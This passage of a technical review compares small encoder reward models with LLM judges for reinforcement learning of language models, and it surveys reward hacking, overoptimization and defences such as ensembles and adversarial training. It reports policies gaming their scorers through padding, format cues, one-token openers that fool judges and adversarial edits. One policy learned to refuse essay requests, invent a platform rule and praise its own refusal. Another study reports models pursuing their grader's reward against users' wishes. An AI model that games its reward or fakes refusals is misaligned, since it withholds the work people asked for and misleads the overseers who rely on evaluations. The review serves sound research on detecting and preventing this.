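One of the paper's examples also raises doubts about accuracy. The prompt asks who Jagadeesh Kanna is, in three sentences. PrefBERT's policy describes the founder of an online furniture company, the untrained policy describes an actor in Malayalam films, and the 72-billion-parameter model describes an actor and director in Kannada films. At most one of these can be right. The accompanying analysis praises the first answer for its depth and context but doesn't discuss whether it is true. If the raters read other answers in the same way, their scores reflect style more than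 factual accuracy.

### A similarity reward against an LLM judge

Pappone and colleagues did include an LLM judge among their rewards. They first trained their 8-billion-parameter policy, an Italian version of a DeepSeek model, on textbooks and the tutors' explanations, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with six answers per prompt. One run rewarded the explanation for its embedding similarity to the tutor's text. Other runs replaced this reward with ROUGE-L or an LLM judge's score and left the other three rewards unchanged.

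Three language models then compared the explanations in pairs on questions in logic, mathematics and physics. Pappone and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating gap / 400))

The policy trained with the similarity reward had a rating of 1554, and the one trained with the LLM judge had a rating of 1481. The first policy should therefore win about 60% of comparisons between them, counting ties as half a win. The policy trained with ROUGE-L reached 1507, so the similarity-trained policy should beat it about 57% of the time. Adding ROUGE-L to the similarity reward lowered the rating slightly, to 1542.

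Accuracy was almost the same with all three rewards, at 58.1% with the similarity reward and 58.0% with either alternative. This is probably because all three runs had the same separate reward for correct answers. The choice of explanation reward affected how other language models judged the explanations, but there is no evidence that it helped the policy solve more problems.

This judge may not have been representative of LLM judges. The model fine-tuned on textbooks and explanations already had a rating of 1485 without any reinforcement learning, so 1,000 steps with the judge apparently added nothing that the raters valued. Pappone and colleagues don't name the judge. They also summed their rewards without weights, so a judge whose scores barely varied would have had little influence beside the other three rewards. Judges can do better in other settings. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen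 and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge rank competing answers in repeated tournaments, and their policy's research reports scored 4.52 points higher than with the best of the other rewards they tried.

Pappone and colleagues also call the judge less stable, based on the wider error bars around its policy's rating. They write that each model had three independent runs, but in the chart's caption they define the bars as the range across the three models that did the rating. If the caption is right, the wide bars mean that the raters disagreed about this policy, and they aren't evidence about whether training with a judge is unstable.

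No human rated the explanations, although the project aimed to make them clear to students. OnePix Academy, the company that supplied the textbooks, commissioned the research to improve its own models. The similarity network may be a decoder, so the result is stronger evidence for small scorers in general than for encoders in particular.

### Three Longformers and a small policy

In an older experiment, outside raters did read the answers. Wu and colleagues trained T5-large, a language model with about 770 million parameters, against their three Longformer encoders, which have about 150 million parameters each and score relevance, factuality and completeness. They first trained T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers, then with PPO. For comparison, they trained another policy against a single Longformer that had learned from overall preferences between answers.

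Crowdworkers marked the errors in answers to 200 test questions. The policy trained against three encoders made fewer factual errors than either the starting policy or the policy trained against a single encoder of overall preferences. Its answers were more complete than the starting policy's in 23% of cases, less complete in 11.5%, and tied in the rest. It made about as many irrelevant or repetitive statements as the starting policy, while the single-encoder policy made more.

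The difference in overall quality was less clear. Workers preferred the policy with three encoders in 61 cases (30.5%) and the other policy in 49 (24.5%), a gap that often occurs by chance. So splitting the reward into parts reduced specific errors, but we can't tell from this experiment whether readers would notice an improvement in the whole answer.

The single preference encoder picked the better answer in only 57.2% of test pairs, while the other three encoders were right about 70% to 78% of the time on their narrower tasks. Training against the preference encoder still greatly reduced factual errors, so a weak scorer can evidently improve a policy, at least when the policy is small and its answers are short.

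Removing one of the three encoders allowed the policy to raise another encoder's score with worse answers. Without the relevance encoder, the policy copied large parts of the source passages, and the average answer grew from 102 tokens to 179, close to the limit of 200. The completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74. Without the factuality encoder, the relevance score rose, but the policy gave short, direct answers that ignored the passages and, as a result, contained many invented facts.

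Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough to increase the average answer length from 75 tokens to 110. By the encoders' scores, the answers also became more factual and complete, but less relevant. A developer who combines several encoders therefore still has to decide how long a good answer should be and set the weights accordingly.

Wu and colleagues also compared their policy with ChatGPT, but they read ChatGPT's answers themselves instead of scoring them with the encoders, because reward models trained on T5's outputs might not generalise to text from such a different model. The same problem could arise with a policy whose answers change a great deal during training.

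### PairRM and policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters

PairRM has been used to train larger policies than PrefBERT has, and it doesn't need reference answers. It is a 400-million-parameter encoder from the DeBERTa family, trained on human preference data. It takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that one is better than the other.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (SPPO), used PairRM as the only source of feedback for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SPPO runs in three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each. In every round, the policy writes five answers to each prompt, and PairRM compares them with one another to estimate each answer's win rate, which is its average chance of winning. SPPO keeps the answers with the highest and lowest PairRM scores and trains the policy to make an answer more likely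 if its win rate is above one half and less likely if it is below. The further the win rate is from one half, the larger the intended change.

Wu, Sun and colleagues also trained Mistral with two established methods, DPO and IPO, which use only the difference between the two answers in a pair. All three methods used the same prompts and the same encoder. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a policy's answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The win rates below are corrected for GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

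| Mistral 7B | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, win rate | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| SPPO, characters per answer | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |
| DPO, win rate | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| DPO, characters per answer | 1,676 | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 |
| IPO, win rate | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| IPO, characters per answer | 1,676 | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 |

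SPPO trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B using PairRM, a small encoder, as the preference model, and both improved in every round. Llama improved more. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9% to 38.8%, while the average length of its answers grew by less than a tenth. PairRM is about a twentieth of Llama's size and judged the answers without reference answers.

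Training with IPO against the same encoder led to a decline after the first round. PairRM's scores didn't reveal this. They favoured every method's later versions over its earlier ones, and IPO's final policy over SPPO's. With GPT-4 as the judge, that IPO policy was more than eight points behind. Wu, Sun and colleagues believe that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers. Length can't fully explain DPO's results, because its final answers were about as long as SPPO's but won less often. DPO also reduced the policy's accuracy on a set of school-level mathematics problems from 41.9% to 32.3%, whereas accuracy after SPPO was 42.7%.

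A developer who looked only at PairRM's scores would have chosen the wrong policy here. The training method mattered as much as the reward model, so a good result with one algorithm does not guarantee that the same encoder will be safe to use with another.

Wu, Sun and colleagues argue that SPPO did not overoptimize. As evidence, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from the final policy and used PairRM to pick the best, which raised the win rate from 28.5% to 32.1%. PairRM could therefore still distinguish better answers from worse ones after three rounds of training against it. This is reassuring, but three rounds is a short run, and they also used PairRM's own rankings to choose the training settings.

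Other tests show smaller gains. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, Mistral's score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round before rising to 7.59. On Arena-Hard, which uses 500 difficult user requests, it rose from 12.6 to 23.3. Language models graded both tests, so the PairRM results have the same gap as those for the similarity reward.

PairRM has remained in use. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses it to supply preferences for policies with 2.7, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and treats those preferences as the ground truth. This is convenient for studying training methods, but it can't show where the encoder is wrong.

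### Long stories in a famous author's style

The longest texts come from *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, 2025), in which an encoder judged style. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write stories of 1,200 to 1,500 words in the style of Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Thomas Hardy or Mark Twain, with a separate policy for each author.

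The main reward came from GTE-large, an encoder with about 430 million parameters that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. Before fine-tuning, it could barely tell authors apart, with an average similarity of 0.72 for two passages by the same author and 0.66 for passages by different authors. Liu, Bahja and colleagues trained it on 100,000 pairs of passages from public-domain novels. For some pairs, they had a language model rewrite part of each passage to create intermediate similarity labels. After training, the average was 0.68 for the same author and 0.27 for different authors. A version of ModernBERT also improved, though its averages ended up closer together.

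During GRPO, the encoder scored each story by comparing it with a passage from the target author's book. This score made up 60% of the reward. Another 30% came from a 7-billion-parameter LLM judge that rated the story's quality, and 10% came from a check on its length and whether it had a proper ending. The policy therefore had an incentive to write a coherent story as well as to imitate the author.

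The trained policies averaged 0.893 out of 1 for style, while GPT-oss-120B, a much larger open model that was only prompted, averaged 0.516. But the encoder that supplied the reward also produced these scores. They show that the policies learned to score well on that encoder, and a reader might not recognize Austen's style in the output.

The Austen score is suspiciously good. Liu, Bahja and colleagues set the top of the scale at a level of similarity that only a quarter of genuine same-author pairs exceed, and the Austen policy averaged 0.984. By the encoder's measure, about three quarters of those genuine pairs were no closer to each other than the policy's typical story was to Austen. Part of this has an innocent explanation, because the genuine pairs came from different books and the policy always imitated the same one. But Liu, Bahja and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may still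 react to vocabulary and subject matter. A policy could then raise its score by borrowing the words and social world of *Pride and Prejudice* without reproducing Austen's sentence structure.

The KL penalty did little to keep these policies close to their starting point. Its coefficient was 0.0005, a hundredth of the value Pappone and colleagues used, because larger penalties limited the reward and made training less stable. The dataset also had only 50 plots, a few of them kept for testing, and Liu, Bahja and colleagues warn that so few plots can encourage repeated structures such as similar openings. Blind ratings by readers who know the four authors' work would be an inexpensive way to find out how much of the improvement is real.

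### The experiments side by side

The largest policies in these experiments have 8 billion parameters, and none is more than about 20 times the size of its scorer. Only the Longformer experiment used human raters from outside the research team, and it had the smallest policy.

| Scorer | Scorer size | Policy size | Ratio | Needs a reference? | Evaluator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefBERT (Li and colleagues) | 150 million | 1.5 billion | 10 | Yes | GPT-4 | Rating rose from 3.21 to 3.74 |
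| PrefBERT (Li and colleagues) | 150 million | 3 billion | 20 | Yes | GPT-4 and four authors | GPT-4: 3.59 to 3.98; authors: 3.21 to 3.36 |
| Similarity network, possibly a decoder (Pappone and colleagues) | 600 million | 8 billion | 13 | Yes | Three LLMs | Elo of 1554, against 1481 with an LLM judge |
| Three Longformers (Wu and colleagues) | About 150 million each | About 770 million | 5 | No, but needs source passages | Crowdworkers | Fewer factual errors, more complete answers |
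| PairRM with SPPO (Wu, Sun and colleagues) | 400 million | 7 billion | 18 | No | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate rose from 17.1% to 28.5% |
| PairRM with SPPO (Wu, Sun and colleagues) | 400 million | 8 billion | 20 | No | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate rose from 22.9% to 38.8% |
| GTE-large for style, plus an LLM judge (Liu, Bahja and colleagues) | About 430 million | 8 billion | 18 | Yes, a passage by the author | The same encoder | Style score of 0.893, against 0.516 for GPT-oss-120B |

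## How do policies exploit classifiers, and are LLM judges harder to exploit?

When Mistral-7B was trained with IPO against the encoder PairRM, its PairRM scores kept rising after its win rate had begun to fall. Researchers call this reward hacking. It happens because training makes high-scoring text more likely, whatever the reason for the high score, so text that the scorer overrates also becomes more likely.

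### How a useful cue goes bad

A classifier learns whatever separates good answers from bad ones in its training data. Suppose annotators prefer the answer with more useful points, and each point takes about 50 words. The longer answer then wins nearly every comparison, so a classifier that only counts words looks very accurate. Say its score is the number of words divided by 100. The table shows the advantages GRPO would compute for two groups of four answers, one from early in training and one from after the policy has started padding its answers.

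| Answer | Early: points | Early: words | Early: advantage | Late: points | Late: words | Late: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100 | −1.34 | 5 | 250 | −1.07 |
| B | 3 | 150 | −0.45 | 5 | 300 | −0.53 |
| C | 4 | 200 | 0.45 | 4 | 350 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 250 | 1.34 | 3 | 500 | 1.60 |

The classifier ranks all four answers in the early group correctly, but in the late group the answer with the fewest points gets the largest advantage. The classifier and its accuracy on the original test set haven't changed. Padding is also easier to learn than adding useful points, because it requires no knowledge.

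Policies can find such cues without help. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) tested a fake reward that favoured answers containing the word "absolutely". Policies that reason before answering started inserting the word sooner than policies that don't, but both eventually used it almost as often as possible.

### Cues, knowledge and unfamiliar text

Formatting is a surface cue, like length. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. This cue may partly explain why OpenAssistant's encoder did poorly on reasoning and TinyRM's specialist did well. Running both encoders on the swapped pairs would test this and take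 little compute.

Policies can also exploit an encoder's missing knowledge. If an encoder hasn't stored who founded a company, it can't distinguish a fluent false claim about the founder from a true one. Inventing details then doesn't lower the policy's reward, and may raise it if detailed answers usually scored well in the training data. Better training against surface cues won't fix this, because the encoder needs evidence to check the claim against, such as the source passages that the Longformer factuality model received. Small encoders are probably at their greatest disadvantage on factual claims, since larger decoders tend to store more facts.

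The last weakness is that a classifier must score every input, even text unlike anything in its training data, and that score may be high. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that a policy training on mathematics problems began to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and its verifier marked these answers as correct. The verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote out its reasoning, so this failure isn't limited to classifiers.

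### What a reference answer changes

A reference answer makes some exploits harder. For example, the policy trained with PrefBERT ended up much less verbose than the one trained without references. A reference answer can also expose a false claim if the reference answer covers the same fact.

But the policy is then rewarded for imitating the reference. It isn't given the references during GRPO, so it can't copy them directly, but it can learn what they have in common, such as their usual length, tone and vocabulary. If most references open with a definition, opening with one will tend to raise the score on every prompt, including those that don't call for it. Pappone and colleagues subtract the average similarity from their reward, which should remove part of this gain, because a common style brings an answer closer to the average text as well as to the tutor's. An answer that makes a valid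 point missing from the reference, or uses a better structure, may also score lower than a duller one that follows the reference closely.

### Stress tests of reward models

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues altered the prompts and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, introducing typos, adding extra quotation marks and renaming variables in code. They tested seven classifiers with 3 billion to about 30 billion parameters and three generative reward models with 8 or 70 billion, all of them decoders. Both types lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance, and larger models were not consistently more robust. The classifier that did best on the original text no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

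Those changes were fixed in advance, while a policy keeps adapting to its scorer. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested something closer to this, using a program that searched for edits to raise a bad text's score. Their reward models were decoders too, but they also attacked a retriever built on BERT-base, which is an encoder. The retriever scores a passage by the cosine similarity between the passage's vector and the query's. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of edits in brackets.

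| Model | Typos and word shuffles | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Adding an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base retriever | 99.7% (63) | 100% (16) | 100% (34) | 31.2% |
| The same, after adversarial training | 93.5% (163) | 100% (24) | 100% (44) | 10.4% |
| Reward model, 3 billion | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.3% |
| The same, after adversarial training | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

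The retriever and reward model results are not directly comparable. The retriever test required an edited irrelevant passage to outrank all others in a collection of 8.8 million, while the reward model test only required a rejected answer to outscore the preferred one. BERT is also much older than ModernBERT. Still, the last column gives reason for caution about embedding rewards like the one Pappone and colleagues used, because adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised the retriever's similarity score in almost a third of cases.

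The search could also try up to 131,072 edited versions of a single text, far more than a policy would produce for one prompt. But a policy learns across prompts, so one exploit that works on most of them can do a lot of damage.

### Short inputs that fool LLM judges

LLM judges are also easy to fool, sometimes with a single character. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run in which the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write openers such as "Thought process:" without a solution, and the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept accepting them.

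Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such inputs, including a colon and a blank space, on five sets of reasoning questions. The LLM judges were given each question and its correct answer, and had to judge whether the response matched that answer.

| Judge | Accepted on average | Accepted in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% |
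| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Larger judges were not reliably harder to exploit. Among the Qwen models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy and resistance to exploitation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's average to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's to 40.4%.

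Leaving out the question helped more. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 72-billion-parameter judge's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero when it was given only the response and the correct answer. Perhaps a judge that is given the question starts to solve it, then grades the response as if it contained the judge's own solution. PrefBERT isn't given the question either, which might offer some protection. Nobody seems to have tested these inputs on an encoder, although it would take only minutes.

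### Where classifiers resist better

The closest comparison between classifiers and LLM judges comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues, who tested 13 kinds of deceptive answer on several mathematics verifiers. Two of the verifiers, the xVerify models with 500 million and 3 billion parameters, give a verdict without reasoning first. In the main results, no kind of attack fooled either of them more than 1.1% of the time. Among the generative verifiers, a general mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted up to 77.9% of one kind of deceptive answer, and the general-verifier model, which its developers had trained specifically for verification, accepted up to 28.5%.

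The advantage persisted in training, where the reward that included the larger xVerify model stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's independent assessment. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons. A deceptive answer can steer a judge's written reasoning, a step that models giving a direct verdict skip. Training on a yes-or-no label may also teach a model to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

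The result is encouraging for encoders, which also give a direct verdict, but xVerify is a decoder and was checking short answers against a known solution. Attack rates also depend heavily on the setup. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model accepted two thirds of the inputs in Zhao and colleagues' test but only 1.2% here. A scorer can also resist attacks by being strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a 7-billion-parameter reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

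### Training against judges on open-ended prompts

Open-ended answers are a harder test for LLM judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold standard. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores, then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

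Some of the judges returned a score without reasoning, which makes them similar to a discriminative reward model. Every policy trained against one of these judges ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the gold standard's rating fell. With a larger judge, the gold standard's rating usually peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge detailed grading criteria from the gold standard made it more accurate, but the policy trained against it still exploited it.

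Judges that reasoned before judging only seemed to solve the problem. The gold standard's ratings rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly, but Liu, Yu and colleagues found that the Llama policy used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. Asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, for example, it refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, added a fake marker for the end of the response and praised its own refusal.

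The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. Liu, Yu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect it.

Reasoning judges were therefore harder to exploit in that the policy needed more steps to find a strategy, but the strategy it found was worse than padding and misled the evaluators too. An encoder can't follow instructions hidden in an answer, so a policy can't exploit it that way. It might still give a high score to a fake refusal, or to any other unfamiliar text. The results with non-reasoning judges suggest that on open-ended prompts without a reference, a direct scorer of any size will fail if training goes on long enough.

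Policies can also learn to pursue what they believe their grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changed what versions of OpenAI's o3 believed their grader rewarded, and found that versions from later in training tended to follow those beliefs more, even against users' or developers' wishes.

### KL penalties and ensembles

A KL penalty discourages both improvements and exploits. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that adding one didn't stop the policy from hacking their non-reasoning judges. Li and colleagues also used one in their PrefBERT runs, and the policy still came to use Markdown in most of its answers.

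In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a strong penalty, with a coefficient of 0.2, prevented overoptimization but left the policy considerably worse than it could have been. Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained the 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a 44-million-parameter decoder reward model and used a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard.

A small encoder doesn't reduce the computation this defence needs, because the trainer has to run the starting model on every answer to compute the penalty. For a policy of 7 billion parameters and an answer of 1,000 tokens, that takes about 14 trillion operations, about 47 times as many as a 150-million-parameter encoder needs to process the same answer.

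Coste and colleagues got better results by combining five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They tried two cautious ways of merging the scores:

worst case = lowest of the five scores

uncertainty-weighted = average score − λ × variance of the five scores

Suppose the five models score an ordinary answer at 0.70, 0.72, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.69, and an exploit at 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.30. The exploit scores higher on a plain average, 0.80 to 0.70, but lower under the worst-case rule, 0.30 to 0.68. Under the uncertainty-weighted rule, the result depends on λ, the weight of the variance penalty. The exploit's scores have a variance of 0.063, so it still scores higher with λ at 0.5, which worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n. It scores lower only if λ is above about 1.6. Because variance depends on the scale of the scores, anyone using this rule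 with an encoder that scores from 0 to 1 should retune λ.

In best-of-n, both cautious rules eliminated overoptimization, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In PPO they reduced it, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss in performance. But an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share, and models with the same pretraining and data probably share many. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) cites this study, another from 2023 by Eisenstein and colleagues, and several later ones as evidence that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

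Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one 1.3-billion-parameter model three output heads and reports about the same gold reward as with three separate models. Small encoders make this shortcut less necessary, because scoring an answer with five 150-million-parameter encoders takes less than a tenth of the computation needed with one 8-billion-parameter decoder. A developer could also combine encoders from different families, such as ModernBERT, Ettin and DeBERTa, whose errors are less likely to coincide. None of these ensemble experiments used encoders, but Coste and colleagues found gains with reward models as small as 7 million parameters.

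### Hardening and retraining the scorer

Another approach is to train the scorer on examples that would otherwise fool it. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each training answer and penalised their reward model for scoring the two versions differently:

loss = (score − rating)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

PrefBERT already uses the first term as its loss, so a developer could add the second without changing the design. With α at 10, their usual setting, a gap of 0.1 between an answer and its paraphrase adds as much to the loss as an error of 0.32 in the rating. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the 28 changes reduced the hardened model's accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary one. Hardening also lowered accuracy on the unaltered questions, from 70.6% to 66.4%.

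Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrase training gave little protection against their search program. The two findings are compatible because a model can become less sensitive to ordinary rewording and still have weaknesses that a search can find. Their own combination of typos, word swaps, inserted sentences and small changes to the token vectors protected the reward model better, as the earlier table shows, and barely affected its ordinary accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained against a hardened reward model won 46.1% of comparisons with one trained against the ordinary version and lost 39.9%. This gain is modest, and the evidence for it is limited because another language model judged the comparisons.

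Training on examples of a known exploit can be a very effective defence against it. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to a verifier's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter verifier accepted 0.1% of the empty inputs on average and agreed with human judgments as closely as GPT-4o did.

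However, new exploits appear during training, so the scorer may need to be updated as the policy changes. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) repeatedly retrained a simple logistic model to distinguish GPT-5.1's example answers from the policy's latest ones. This scorer used eight features, including length and an LLM's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. When they froze the scorer, the policy exploited it through length, and retraining suppressed this. If the policy's answers become longer than the examples, the retrained scorer can use the extra length to identify them and give them lower scores.

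In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for exploits more deliberately, by training a policy to attack a frozen reward model. They train a second model to recognise the attacks from the reward model's internal representations. This detector also helped suppress exploits in domains it was not trained on.

Small encoders train quickly enough for a developer to retrain one several times during a run. Labels remain the main expense. At the prices in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, labeling 2,000 new comparisons would cost $120 with GPT-4 or $1,340 with human annotators.

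### Combined rewards and outside checks

Combining rewards can help if each one catches errors the others miss, but it matters how they are combined. Huang, Zeng and colleagues checked mathematics answers with a fixed set of rules and consulted a language model only when the rules rejected an answer. This raised average test accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3%, because the rules had been rejecting correct answers in unusual formats. But an answer needed to pass only one of the two checks, so a wrong answer was rewarded whenever the language model accepted it. For long answers, it is safer to let each component block the reward, for example by giving no credit to an answer that is empty, off-topic or far too long.

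Even when a reward has several components, the policy may exploit a gap that none of them covers. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a policy trained with such a reward whose answers shrank until they were almost as short as the rules allowed. Training became stable once the reward included a minimum length. Adding components takes little compute with a small encoder, but the encoder doesn't help the developer foresee which ones are missing.

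The remaining defence is to stop training when a separate evaluator's scores stop improving. At each checkpoint, Huang, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. After about 450 steps, the hacked verifier's reward rose sharply and diverged from GPT-4o's grades, which later fell steeply. Grading 1,000 answers at each of 20 checkpoints would require 20,000 judgements, about 5% of the number of answers that *ACE-RL* generated in its run. A developer who scores every answer with a small encoder can therefore spend some of the savings on occasional checks by a much stronger evaluator.

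The evaluator shouldn't be the model that labelled the encoder's training data, because the two are likely to miss the same problems. The fake refusals that Liu, Yu and colleagues found show that even an unrelated judge may not be enough. People should also read a few dozen answers at each checkpoint. They would have immediately noticed that the policy producing the fake refusals wasn't writing the essays.

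## How does overoptimization depend on the reward model's size and data?

In several of the runs described so far, the policy improved for a while before exploits came to dominate its outputs. A developer therefore wants to know how long training against a given reward model stays useful, and how much a larger reward model or more labels would extend that period. All the measurements come from models that aren't pure encoders. Most are decoders, although some of these are far smaller than PrefBERT.

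### A large reward model in place of people

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires measuring a policy's answers many times, and human ratings cost too much for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They labeled pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. Then they optimized a policy against a proxy and measured the results with the gold model.

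The proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues left out two smaller ones that did barely better than chance. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments and 6 billion in a few. All the models were GPT-3 decoders, and the reward models had a scoring layer on top. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and 90,000 of them were used for training. The answer with the higher gold score was always marked as preferred, so the labels contained no noise.

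One of their prompts, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows what can go wrong. The policy wrote many answers, and the one scored highest by a proxy with 12 million parameters was selected. Out of 10 answers, this was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but the averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. As the number of answers grows, the average proxy score keeps rising, while the average gold score rises and then falls.

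### The two curves

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score with two short formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and let R be the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. Then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α mostly determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. (This β is not the KL penalty coefficient, which is often also called β.) In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. One can therefore read the second formula as a learning curve.

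The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / (2β), with a gain of α² / (4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β × exp(α/β − 1)

Here is an example for best-of-n with α at 1. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

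| | β = 0.25 | β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2 | 4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 nats | 16 nats |
| Gain at the peak | 1 | 2 |
| Gain at 16 nats | 0 | 2 |

Halving β doubles the maximum gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. At 16 nats, where the gain from the better proxy peaks, the gain from the worse one has fallen back to zero.

In reinforcement learning, the peak is more sensitive to β because β sits inside an exponential. With α again at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the maximum gain by about a third, so a small error in estimating β can put the predicted peak far from the true one. When the peak's location is uncertain, it is better to stop early. On the best-of-n curve, stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses about 9% of the maximum gain, while going on to twice the ideal loses about 17%.

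### Best-of-n measured in nats

Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's parameters, but it does change which answers come out, so it also has a KL divergence from the starting policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the share of all possible answers with a lower proxy score than a given answer. Any of the n samples could be that answer, and best-of-n selects it if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Best-of-n therefore multiplies the answer's probability by n × u^(n−1). The logarithm of this factor, averaged over the selected answers, is log n − (n − 1)/n.

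| n | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 nats |
| 148 | 4.0 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats |
| 24 million | 16.0 nats |

Chakrabarty and colleagues tried using their writing encoder to select the best of 20 answers, which comes to only 2 nats. At that point, both reward models in the illustrative example would still be improving the answers, and the better one would need 24 million answers per prompt to reach its peak. Overoptimization is probably a small risk for a developer who only uses an encoder to choose among a few dozen answers, unless the encoder is poor.

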